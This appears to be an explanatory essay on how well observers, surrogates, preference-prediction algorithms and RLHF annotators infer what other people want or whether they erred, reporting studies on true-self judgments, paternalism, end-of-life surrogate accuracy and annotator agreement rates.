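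The new model's predictions correlated 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people in the gem puzzle and 0.86 with those of 27 people in the word puzzle. By the Spearman-Brown formula, correlations this high would be possible even if two people's judgments correlated at only about 0.15, although the true figure is probably much higher.

The researchers designed each path to make one kind of mistake look more likely than the others, and fitted the model's settings to the observers' answers. Like the programmer of Armstrong's clickbait detector, they relied on human judgments both to choose the examples and to adjust the result. Models like these may describe people's assumptions about mistakes very well, but they don't provide independent evidence that those assumptions are right.

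An observer can avoid some of these assumptions if the preference has a simple enough form. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where the unknown preference is how bad the person considers one kind of error compared with the other. A doctor, for instance, may mind missing a disease more than treating a healthy patient. If test results were always conclusive, all competent doctors would make the same decisions regardless of which error they minded more, so inconclusive cases reveal more about a doctor's preference. The paper proves that such preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can identify them exactly even if the person decides suboptimally. Carl's friends have a harder task because they don't know in advance what he is weighing against what.

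### Whether observers notice the same mistakes

Very little research directly measures how often observers agree that somebody made a mistake. Alanqary and colleagues came closest, in a supplement to their main experiments. After each of the last two scenes, they asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake and, if so, what it was. Everybody recognized when there had been no mistake, but only 81 percent noticed a mistake in the gem puzzle and 70 percent in the word puzzle. These figures imply that, for scenes with a mistake, two observers would agree at least 69 percent of the time in the gem puzzle and 58 percent in the word puzzle.

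Observers were much worse at identifying mistaken actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and did so correctly only 20 percent of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognizing the mistake. If so, people may seem less able, and perhaps seem to agree less, when asked to explain others' mistakes than when asked what the others were trying to do.

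These figures come from about 50 people who answered two questions each. The tasks were also easier than judging Carl, because observers had a list of the agent's possible goals, nobody disapproved of those goals, and an agent that wanted the red gem had no competing desire for the yellow one.

### Which impulse belongs to the true self

Carl wants to lose weight but eats a doughnut because he wants that too. Observers who say that he gave in to temptation have decided that the wish to lose weight is more truly his. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes a harder case that Joshua Knobe has discussed. Mark Pierpont feels homosexual desires but disapproves of them, as his church taught him to. According to Knobe, members of the public tend to say that the desires show who Pierpont really is, while most philosophers have held that people's deepest commitments define them.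 The two groups would therefore disagree about whether someone who acts on such a desire is being true to himself, as the public tends to think, or making a mistake.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) proposed that observers settle such questions partly by asking which impulse is good. In their first study, 130 people read about someone "different from you in almost every way" who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of his being), his surface self (what he had learned from society or others), or neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

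Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study with 803 Americans and again found the effect, though it was about half as large. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes they read about to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the four neutral ones. Their answers to individual stories varied more than these averages suggest:

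| Subject of the story | Change for the better came from the true self | Change for the worse came from the true self |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Businessman | 78% | 51% |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Parent | 72% | 63% |
| Attitude to ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

The story about alcoholism is most like Carl's. About two thirds of people said that a change away from alcoholism came from the true self, and about a third said so of a change toward it. But observers still disagreed a great deal. Across the 16 versions in the table, two people would agree about 54 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent by chance, a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.06. The preference for good changes therefore hardly helps to predict whether two people will agree.

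Part of this disagreement may have been about what counts as good. In their second study, Newman and colleagues asked 201 liberals and conservatives about changes in a person that one side or the other would favor. The changes conservatives would favor were from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from being unpatriotic to being patriotic. Those liberals would favor included a sexist who came to treat women as equals and a person who stopped denying global warming and began to support the environment. Participants rated whether something deep within the person had always been calling him to change. Each side gave higher ratings to the changes it approved of, though the effect was small.

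The difference between liberals and conservatives was much larger in Lee and Feldman's replication. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated the liberal changes 6.1 on average and the conservative changes 4.9, while conservatives rated them 5.6 and 6.6. Self-described independents rated the two kinds almost equally. By a rough calculation from the averages over four stories, a randomly chosen conservative would rate the conservative changes higher than a randomly chosen liberal would about 81 percent of the time, while the liberal would rate the liberal changes higher only about 61 percent of the time. The gap may be smaller for the liberal changes because they also included a greedy person becoming generous and someone who stopped vandalizing abortion clinics, which many conservatives would welcome too.

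Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, link the same beliefs to other attributions, including what a person values and whether he showed weakness of will. Someone who admires self-discipline might therefore say Carl was weak, while someone who thinks dieting is vain might say he was finally being himself.

The belief that people are good deep down seems to be widespread. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, found it in three cultures that emphasize people's dependence on one another, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. But people who share this belief can still disagree about particular cases. A liberal and a conservative who both assume that a stranger's true self is good may draw opposite conclusions about what he really wants, because they disagree about what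 is good.

### Projecting one's own ideals

People who can prevent what they see as a mistake have to decide what would be better for the other person. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) gave 303 people in Cologne this power over strangers. The strangers would choose between sums of money, some payable that day and some six months later. One menu offered €15 later, €2 today with €9 later, or €4 today with €2 later. Participants could remove any options as long as they left at least one. They could also advise against an option without removing it, so they didn't need to remove it just to express an opinion.

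Participants removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. When they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the stranger 65 percent of the time and worse 26 percent of the time. Thirty-eight percent of participants never removed anything. Two participants chosen at random would agree on whether to remove the least patient option about 56 percent of the time.

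Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations of how participants decided what was good for a stranger. The first is that people project their own mistakes. Someone who often buys doughnuts and regrets it might keep Carl away from the shop to save him from the same regret. If so, the people who were least patient in their own choices should have imposed the most patience on others. The second is that people project their own ideals. Someone who never buys doughnuts might think that Carl shouldn't want one. If so, the most patient people should have been the strictest.

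The results supported the projection of ideals. The researchers measured participants' patience from choices they had made about their own money several days earlier. Among those who removed options, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, and the average limit was about €3. When participants had to pick a single option for the stranger, the difference rose to about €1.60. Those who never removed anything showed much the same pattern when they had to pick, so they had similar opinions about what was good for others but were less willing to enforce them.

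The researchers also tested whether participants removed options to protect strangers from temptation. They delayed all the payments on some menus by a week, so none were immediate. In the hyperbolic model, this makes the smaller, earlier payment less tempting, as moving the shop farther from Carl would. Participants chose more patiently for themselves when payments were delayed, and expected strangers to do the same. If they had been worried about temptation, they should have removed fewer options from the delayed menus. They removed at least as many, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience itself.

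They also misjudged what other people wanted. The least patient participants expected strangers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient ones expected, because both groups overestimated how much others resembled them. As a result, among participants who removed options, 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

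Participants did pay some attention to what the strangers said about themselves. They let people who described themselves as impatient and often regretful take about 31 cents less on the day than people who said they were impatient and happy about it. Observers might also be more lenient with Carl if he said he was content with his choice. But 31 cents is a modest response to a direct statement of regret. It is about half the difference between the most and least patient participants when the researchers included those who never removed anything.

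The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. People who drank less were more likely to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. When observers with similar habits agree that someone else made a mistake, they may be agreeing about how they would like to live themselves.

### Asking people which choice was wrong

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people identify their own mistakes. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first considered six basic rules of rational choice. Under one rule, a person who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. A selected rule could later make a choice that affected the participant's pay, so participants had a reason to select only rules they wanted to follow. They selected the six rules about 85 percent of the time, but selected rules that prescribed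 the opposite only about 10 percent of the time.

Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Those who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

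| What participants did | Conflicts with the standard rules (468) | Conflicts with the reversed rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between one of their choices and a standard rule, they usually decided that the choice had been the mistake. One participant remarked that the lottery choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. A person's decision that their own choice was wrong is better evidence of a mistake than an observer's opinion, because the same person endorsed the rule, made the choice and then withdrew the choice.

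But more than a third of the conflicts remained, and the share varied widely between rules. Participants changed their choices in 78 percent of conflicts with the rule about A, B and C, but in only 29 percent of conflicts with the rule that one should take a lottery with better odds of a larger prize, even though they had selected this rule most often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some participants were tired or did not understand how the more complicated rules applied.

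A larger online experiment with 500 people gave less support to the idea that people were correcting errors. It tested the rule that adding the same extra possibility to two lotteries should not change which one a person prefers. When their choices conflicted with this rule, participants changed the choices 31 percent of the time and dropped the rule 24 percent of the time. The figures were nearly the same for the reversed rule, which makes no sense, at 31 and 22 percent. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to change their choices than to drop the sensible rule, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Some participants may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen.

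Participants judged only their own choices, so the experiments did not measure observer agreement. Researchers could measure target agreement on mistakes by showing other people the same conflicts and asking them to predict whether the participant would change the choice or drop the rule. Predictions would be hardest to score where the participant's own answer depends on when researchers ask. With the values in the earlier example, Carl would say that buying a doughnut would be a mistake if asked at his office, but not if asked at the shop door.

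A false belief seems easier to settle, since a friend can tell Carl how many calories the doughnut has and see whether he still wants it. But it isn't obvious how to help Carl before he learns the truth. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes smoking hardly affects his health. Observers could agree about what the smoker believes and still disagree about whether to give him what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the risks.

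## Predicting what another person would choose

Researchers can check a prediction about someone's choice by asking that person to choose. They have done this most often in medicine, because relatives regularly make decisions for patients who can't communicate. In the United States, these surrogates must try to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment.

An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, so researchers study people who can still answer. In one scenario, a patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a ventilator, and says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Her surrogate separately predicts her answer. Comparing the prediction with her answer measures target agreement, but this method relies on what people say about an illness they are only imagining.

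### Relatives and partners

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

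Later research has found similar accuracy but is less clear about whether discussing the patient's wishes improves it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that included scenarios of dementia or other cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71 percent, with half of the figures between 64 and 75 percent. The lowest and highest figures, 33 and 100 percent, came from a single experiment with 14 pairs, in which surrogates were far more accurate if they had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. A 1998 study of 300 pairs found that surrogates were more accurate if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care, but a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs found that no kind of planning made errors less likely.

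People who talk about death may also differ from others in ways that affect accuracy, so a randomized trial is better evidence. In one such trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement stayed the same or improved on all 12 questions among pairs who had the discussion, and improved on only three in the control group. The gains were not statistically significant, so any benefit was probably modest.

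*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. More than 80 percent felt they knew those wishes rather well or very well. Participants also rated, on a four-point scale, how important 11 items would be to their partner in the last six months of life. On average, they gave the partner's exact answer for 5.1 of the 11 and correctly judged whether the partner considered an item important for 8.6. Only 7.5 percent misjudged whether living without pain was important to their partner, but 42 percent misjudged this for choosing where to die. People who felt they knew their partner's wishes very well averaged more exact answers than those who said they didn't, but the difference was less than one out of 11.

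### Comparing relatives with a fixed rule

An accuracy of 68 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, but an observer can often do that well without knowing anything about the particular patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) applied one rule to every patient, based on surveys of what most Americans say they want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she would have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and does not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because many of these scenarios were easier than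 the ones they left out.

Another article titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives enough detail to show where surrogates go wrong. In it, 200 pairs considered hypothetical strokes, for which the standard treatment was tPA, a clot-dissolving drug.

| Decision | Patients who gave the more common answer | Surrogates who were right | Surrogates who were right when the patient gave the less common answer |
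|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 90.5% | 87% | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 78.5% | 74% | 9 of 43 |

For all three decisions, always predicting the more common answer would have been right slightly more often than the surrogates were, though this requires knowing beforehand which answer was more common. When patients chose the less common answer, surrogates predicted it in only 12 of 67 cases. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore very low, with a kappa of 0.18 for the first decision. For a fourth decision, about a trial with a different design, kappa was −0.02.

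The Swiss partners also did worse than they would have by always choosing the most common answer to each question. On average, they predicted 1.9 of three medical treatment choices correctly, while the most common answers would have been right about 2.2 times. Some of the difference arises because partners could answer "I have no idea", which counted as a failure. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance at predicting patients' preferences. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, but it is a fair description of the stroke decisions after accounting for how common each answer was.

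### Using one's own preference as a guess

A surrogate with little other information can ask what she would want herself, which psychologists call projection. People also project outside medicine. In *Theory of mind on demand*, Roth and Marsella (2026) asked 40 people about the goals of various others. One participant wrote that children aim to steal candy from the fridge, and explained, "I had this goal as a child."

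Projection is a reasonable strategy because one's own preference is evidence of what people in general prefer. Suppose an observer considers every possible split of opinion on a yes-or-no question equally likely. Once she takes her own answer into account, she should think there is a two-thirds chance that the next person will share it.

How often projection succeeds depends on how common each preference is. If a fraction p of people want a treatment, and the observer and target are two people drawn at random, projection is right with probability

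p² + (1 − p)²,

which is the chance that both want the treatment plus the chance that neither does. This is the same as the pairwise agreement between people about what they want for themselves.

| Share of people who want the treatment | Projection is right overall | Right when the target wants it | Right when the target doesn't | Always predicting "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
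| 75% | 63% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Projecting one's own preferences onto others is most useful where nearly everybody wants the same thing, and it fails most often when the other person's preferences are unusual. It is also less accurate than predicting the majority's answer, because some observers have unusual preferences themselves.

If partners have similar preferences, projection is more accurate for them than for random pairs. If 60 percent of people want a treatment and partners' preferences correlate at 0.3, projection will be right about 66 percent of the time. That is close to the average accuracy in the 2006 review, so a surrogate could be about as accurate as most without considering how the patient's preferences might differ from her own.

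Many people expect their partners to choose as they would. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 British people in relationships about a demanding treatment for a fatal illness. If the treatment succeeded, it would restore the patient's current health. If it failed, it would leave the patient bedridden in one scenario and unaware in the other. Participants said at which chances of success, from 90 down to 10 percent, they would accept the treatment for themselves, they would accept it for their partner, and they thought their partner would accept it.

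Participants expected their partners to set almost the same limit on acceptable odds as they did. But when deciding for a partner, they accepted odds about seven percentage points worse than they would have accepted for themselves, and five points worse than they thought the partner would accept. So even a surrogate who predicts a patient's wishes perfectly may not follow them. The partners did not take part, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions were right.

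Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates also tended to choose more aggressive treatments than patients wanted. In the stroke scenarios, surrogates made the opposite mistake more often. For clot removal and the standard trial, 51 turned down something the patient would have accepted, and 27 accepted something the patient would have turned down. Caution might explain both patterns, because people tend to avoid large risks when they choose for someone else, and letting a partner die and agreeing to an experimental treatment are both large risks.

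### Learning from earlier choices

An observer who has seen someone's earlier choices can try to infer that person's preferences, and so rely less on projection. Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, using 32 invented films. Each film was positive or negative in tone, historical or futuristic, and a romance or an action film. Observers saw someone choose between pairs of films from half the set, then predicted the same person's choices from the other half.

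The researchers compared the observers with a standard economic model of choice. The model gives each feature a weight for how much the person likes it and adds up the weights to score each film. It then turns the scores into probabilities, much as the inverse-planning model does with route lengths, using a setting for how random the choices are. Suppose a woman gives romance a weight of 1 and a positive tone a weight of 0.5, and the randomness setting is 1. Offered a gloomy romance and a cheerful action film, she picks the romance with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5), or 0.62. Even an observer who knew her tastes exactly would mispredict about 38 percent of such choices.

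In the first experiment, 50 observers unknowingly watched a simulated person who always picked the film with the higher score. They predicted 77 percent of its later choices. In the second experiment, 49 people from the Stanford community watched the choices of a real participant and predicted 57 percent of the later ones. The model, fitted to the same earlier choices, predicted 59 percent, which was not significantly better. The observers were also more accurate about people whose choices the model predicted well. Much of the drop from 77 percent therefore seems to have occurred because real people chose less consistently or based their choices on things other than the three features.

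Many observers made predictions that depended only on what the target had chosen, but a smaller group still seemed to project, relying entirely on their own tastes. For seven of the 49 observers, a mixture of the two explained the predictions better than either alone. Where observer and target liked the same films, the analysis could not separate projection from learning.

### Algorithms and language models

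A fixed rule about what most patients want would be more accurate if it allowed for differences between patients. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use large surveys to account for these differences. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they relied on evidence that treatment preferences vary with age, gender, education, religion and similar characteristics.

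*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier's team also used, and predicted whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The model's accuracy reached 70.6 percent, higher than that of the participants' partners. But 63 percent of the people in Meier's sample wanted resuscitation, so the model was about seven percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everybody would be.

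Researchers have also tried language models, which can take into account whatever a person has written or chosen. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 how each of 50 simulated patients had chosen between cancer treatments in 28 cases. GPT-4 then predicted 70.5 percent of the patients' other choices correctly. In a test that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five examples to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off.

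The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used 605 simulated patients whose preferences differed more from one another. Each chose between kidneys that differed in how long they would last and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice correctly 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after seeing five. A single choice reveals little about a person, so most of this accuracy probably came from preferences that nearly all the patients shared, such as wanting a kidney to last.

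GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. But the task may have been too easy, because a formula generated the simulated patients' choices. Vélez's observers were 20 percentage points less accurate about real people than about a simulated person.

Language models can also fail to use the information they have. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), they predicted people's opinions about which patient should receive a kidney, and showing them examples of a person's earlier decisions hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples could predict a person's choices fairly well. It was right 82 percent of the time when people had to choose a patient, and 76 percent when they could also say they were undecided.

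### Objections to predictors

Some critics of the 2014 proposal argued that using statistics about similar people, however accurate, cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it leaves out the patient's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model trained on material by or about the individual patient. The group answered objections to this proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

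Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss predictor, object that a correct prediction is not enough, because respecting someone's autonomy means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that understanding comes from knowing her. Earp and colleagues reply that people do not always reason their way to a preference, and that whether a language model understands such reasoning depends on what "understand" means. Their reply is weaker if the objection is about who should decide, because a better model would not resolve that objection.

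Critics also point out that language models contradict themselves and change their answers in response to irrelevant changes in wording. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that people are also sensitive to how a question is framed, and say that only experiments can show whether models or people are more reliable. A personalized predictor also needs evidence of what the patient wanted. If the evidence is clear, a relative or doctor can act on it directly, and if there is hardly any, the predictor has little to learn from. The proposal is therefore most promising for patients who left many indirect clues that no relative has time to read.

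Predictors may also be less accurate for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor that relies on what most people want could be accurate on average but still make most of its mistakes about a minority.

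In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but they wanted to decide how to use its prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

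The stability of a person's preferences limits how reliably anyone can predict their choices. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. A surrogate who remembers exactly what her husband said two years ago may therefore be wrong about what he wants now.

### When observers agree and the target doesn't

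The psychologist David Kenny divides the variation in people's judgments of each other into contributions from the target, the observer and the pair. Suppose three sisters rate how stubborn each of their relatives is. If all three rate their grandfather high, the target contributes to the ratings. If one sister rates everybody high, the observer does. If another sister gets on badly with an uncle and finds him more stubborn than her sisters do, even allowing for how she rates people in general, the difference comes from the pair. In studies of personality, the target usually accounts for well under half of the variation in ratings.

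To separate these contributions, researchers need several observers who all judge the same targets. Most studies of surrogates have only one surrogate per patient, so they cannot show whether the rest of the family would have made the same error.

The target's contribution is what observers agree on, which need not be true. If the grandfather is easygoing but has a gruff voice, all three sisters may call him stubborn. In the film experiment, the observers predicted the target's choices correctly 57 percent of the time and the economic model did so 59 percent of the time, but their predictions matched each other 63 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have matched only about half the time. They must often have made the same mistake, probably because both inferred from the earlier choices a taste that the target then didn't follow.

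People who know someone well can also make the same mistake about what that person values. Clayton and colleagues describe a 2009 study of 267 people with cognitive impairment and their carers. The carers generally knew which values were important to the person, but as a group they underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values.

In the first stroke decision, 195 of the 200 surrogates predicted that the patient would want the drug. Each surrogate judged a different patient, but two chosen at random would have made the same prediction 95 percent of the time. Five patients wanted no treatment, and four of them would have been given the drug if doctors had followed their surrogates' predictions.

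## How often annotators agree on which model answer is better

Companies that train language models pay annotators, also called labelers, to judge the models' answers. Unlike a surrogate, who predicts the choices of someone she knows well, an annotator judges answers for a stranger she knows only from a typed request. Her record of which of two answers is better is called a preference label. Developers train models to write the kind of answer annotators prefer, so disagreement between annotators affects what the models learn.

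Suppose Dana asks a chat assistant, "how do I get rid of moths?" One answer explains how to protect woolen clothes, and the other how to clear out a kitchen cupboard. An annotator who has never met Dana has to say which is better.

### From choices to a reward model

Developers usually learn from such labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers first compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. A reward model takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write summaries with high rewards,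 with a penalty for writing too differently from how it wrote before. The reward model replaces the labelers in this last stage because it can score far more summaries than they could read.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects rewards with choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

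P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model gives the clothes answer 3 and the kitchen answer 1. The difference is 2, so the formula predicts that an annotator will choose the clothes answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the annotator chooses the clothes answer, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If she chooses the kitchen answer, the penalty is 2.13, and the network's settings change much more. With many labels for this pair, the total penalty would be lowest when the predicted probability equaled the share of annotators who chose the clothes answer. If that share were 60 percent, training would shrink the difference in reward to about 0.4.

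The difference in reward therefore reflects how often people choose an answer, not how much better they think it is. The difference will be large if everybody slightly prefers the clothes answer, but small if 60 percent strongly prefer it and 40 percent strongly prefer the other. Meta's researchers partly corrected for this in *Llama 2* (2023) by also asking annotators whether the chosen answer was significantly, slightly or only negligibly better. The training then required a larger difference in reward where the preference was stronger. These labels still don't show whether either answer is any good, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged.

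In most cases the network has to estimate these shares from similar pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. A single label can't show whether people disagree about a pair, so researchers have to measure disagreement separately by giving some pairs to several people.

### What annotators are asked

Annotators could judge the answers to Dana in several ways. An annotator who chooses the answer she likes best may pick the kitchen one because she has moths in her own flour. If she follows a rulebook, she may reject that answer because it recommends a dangerous pesticide. She attributes something to another person only if she tries to choose what Dana wanted, because then she has to guess where Dana's moths are.

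*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on requests that came mostly from customers. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per request. The researchers told them to infer what the person who wrote the request intended, and to skip the request if the task was very unclear. The guidelines for the final evaluations give "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of a helpful answer.

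This is a direct request for an attribution, but the same guidelines contain rules about truthfulness and harm. For borderline cases they include the question "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which invites annotators to consult their own taste. The rules also changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in most of the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore reverse her ranking of the same two answers between the two stages without changing her mind about what the user wanted.

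Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. Their labelers were therefore partly predicting what the researchers would choose. In Bai and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers chat with a model about anything they liked and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful. A crowdworker comparing replies to her own question was reporting her own preference rather than attributing one to someone else.

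### The published figures

Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed 72 percent of the time, two researchers 73 percent, and a labeler and a researcher 77 percent. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

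In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. They reported agreement rates with and without ties. Meta's researchers used a seven-point scale and reported Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for similar scores. AC2 and kappa estimate chance agreement differently, so their values can't be compared directly.

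In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers on university subjects. Any two of the students agreed between 77 and 80 percent of the time. Other researchers have asked people to score answers or conversations one at a time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated how well 900 answers supported the user's agency. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), people rated how factually accurate, easy to understand and satisfying conversations were.

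| Study | Task | Who is compared | Options and ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Labelers | Two, indifference excluded | 72% | κ 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Same | Researchers | Two, indifference excluded | 73% | κ 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Same | Labelers and researchers | Two, indifference excluded | 77% | κ 0.54 |
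| Ouyang and colleagues | Varied written requests | Screened contractors | Ranking with ties, counting of ties not stated | 73% | κ 0.45 if ties are left out |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Same | Unscreened contractors | Same | 77% | κ 0.55 if ties are left out |
| Bai and colleagues | Open conversation | Researchers and crowdworkers | Two, weakest preferences dropped | 63% | κ 0.26 |
| *Llama 2* | Chat, mainly helpfulness | Three annotators | Seven-point scale | Not given | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 |
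| Zheng and colleagues | Set questions with follow-ups | Mostly graduate students | Three, including a tie | 63% to 67% | κ 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same | Same | Two, ties excluded | 81% to 82% | κ 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Jin and colleagues | University subjects, in Chinese | Doctoral students | Three, including a tie | 77% to 80% | κ about 0.57 to 0.68, depending on ties |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Support for the user's agency | One worker and the average of the others | Scores | Not applicable | α 0.32 |
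| *Clarify User Expertise* | Conversations suited to the user's expertise | Participants | Scores | Not applicable | AC2 0.52 to 0.87 |

The kappas are calculated from the raw rates, on the assumption that people chose the first and second answers equally often. The range for Jin and colleagues is based on the students' average agreement of 78 percent. It runs from the kappa if the students never called a tie to the kappa if they used all three options equally often.

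Most of the two-way kappas are near 0.46, the value in the earlier example of 73 percent agreement. Jin and colleagues present their figure as an improvement on the 60 to 75 percent common in earlier work, but it is hard to know whether people agreed more in 2025 than in 2020 because the tasks, answers and rules for ties all differed. Language models also wrote the requests in Jin and colleagues' data set, so there was no user whose wishes the students could misread.

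### Ties and close calls

How researchers treat ties can change the agreement rate by almost 20 percentage points. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first-turn figures cover 721 pairs of human verdicts. In the 479 pairs where neither person called a tie, they chose the same answer 81 percent of the time. In the other 242, at least one person called a tie, and by subtraction both did so about 66 times, or 27 percent. People agreed fairly well on which answer was better when both had a preference, but poorly on whether there was a difference worth reporting. Excluding the ties raises kappa from 0.43 to 0.62.

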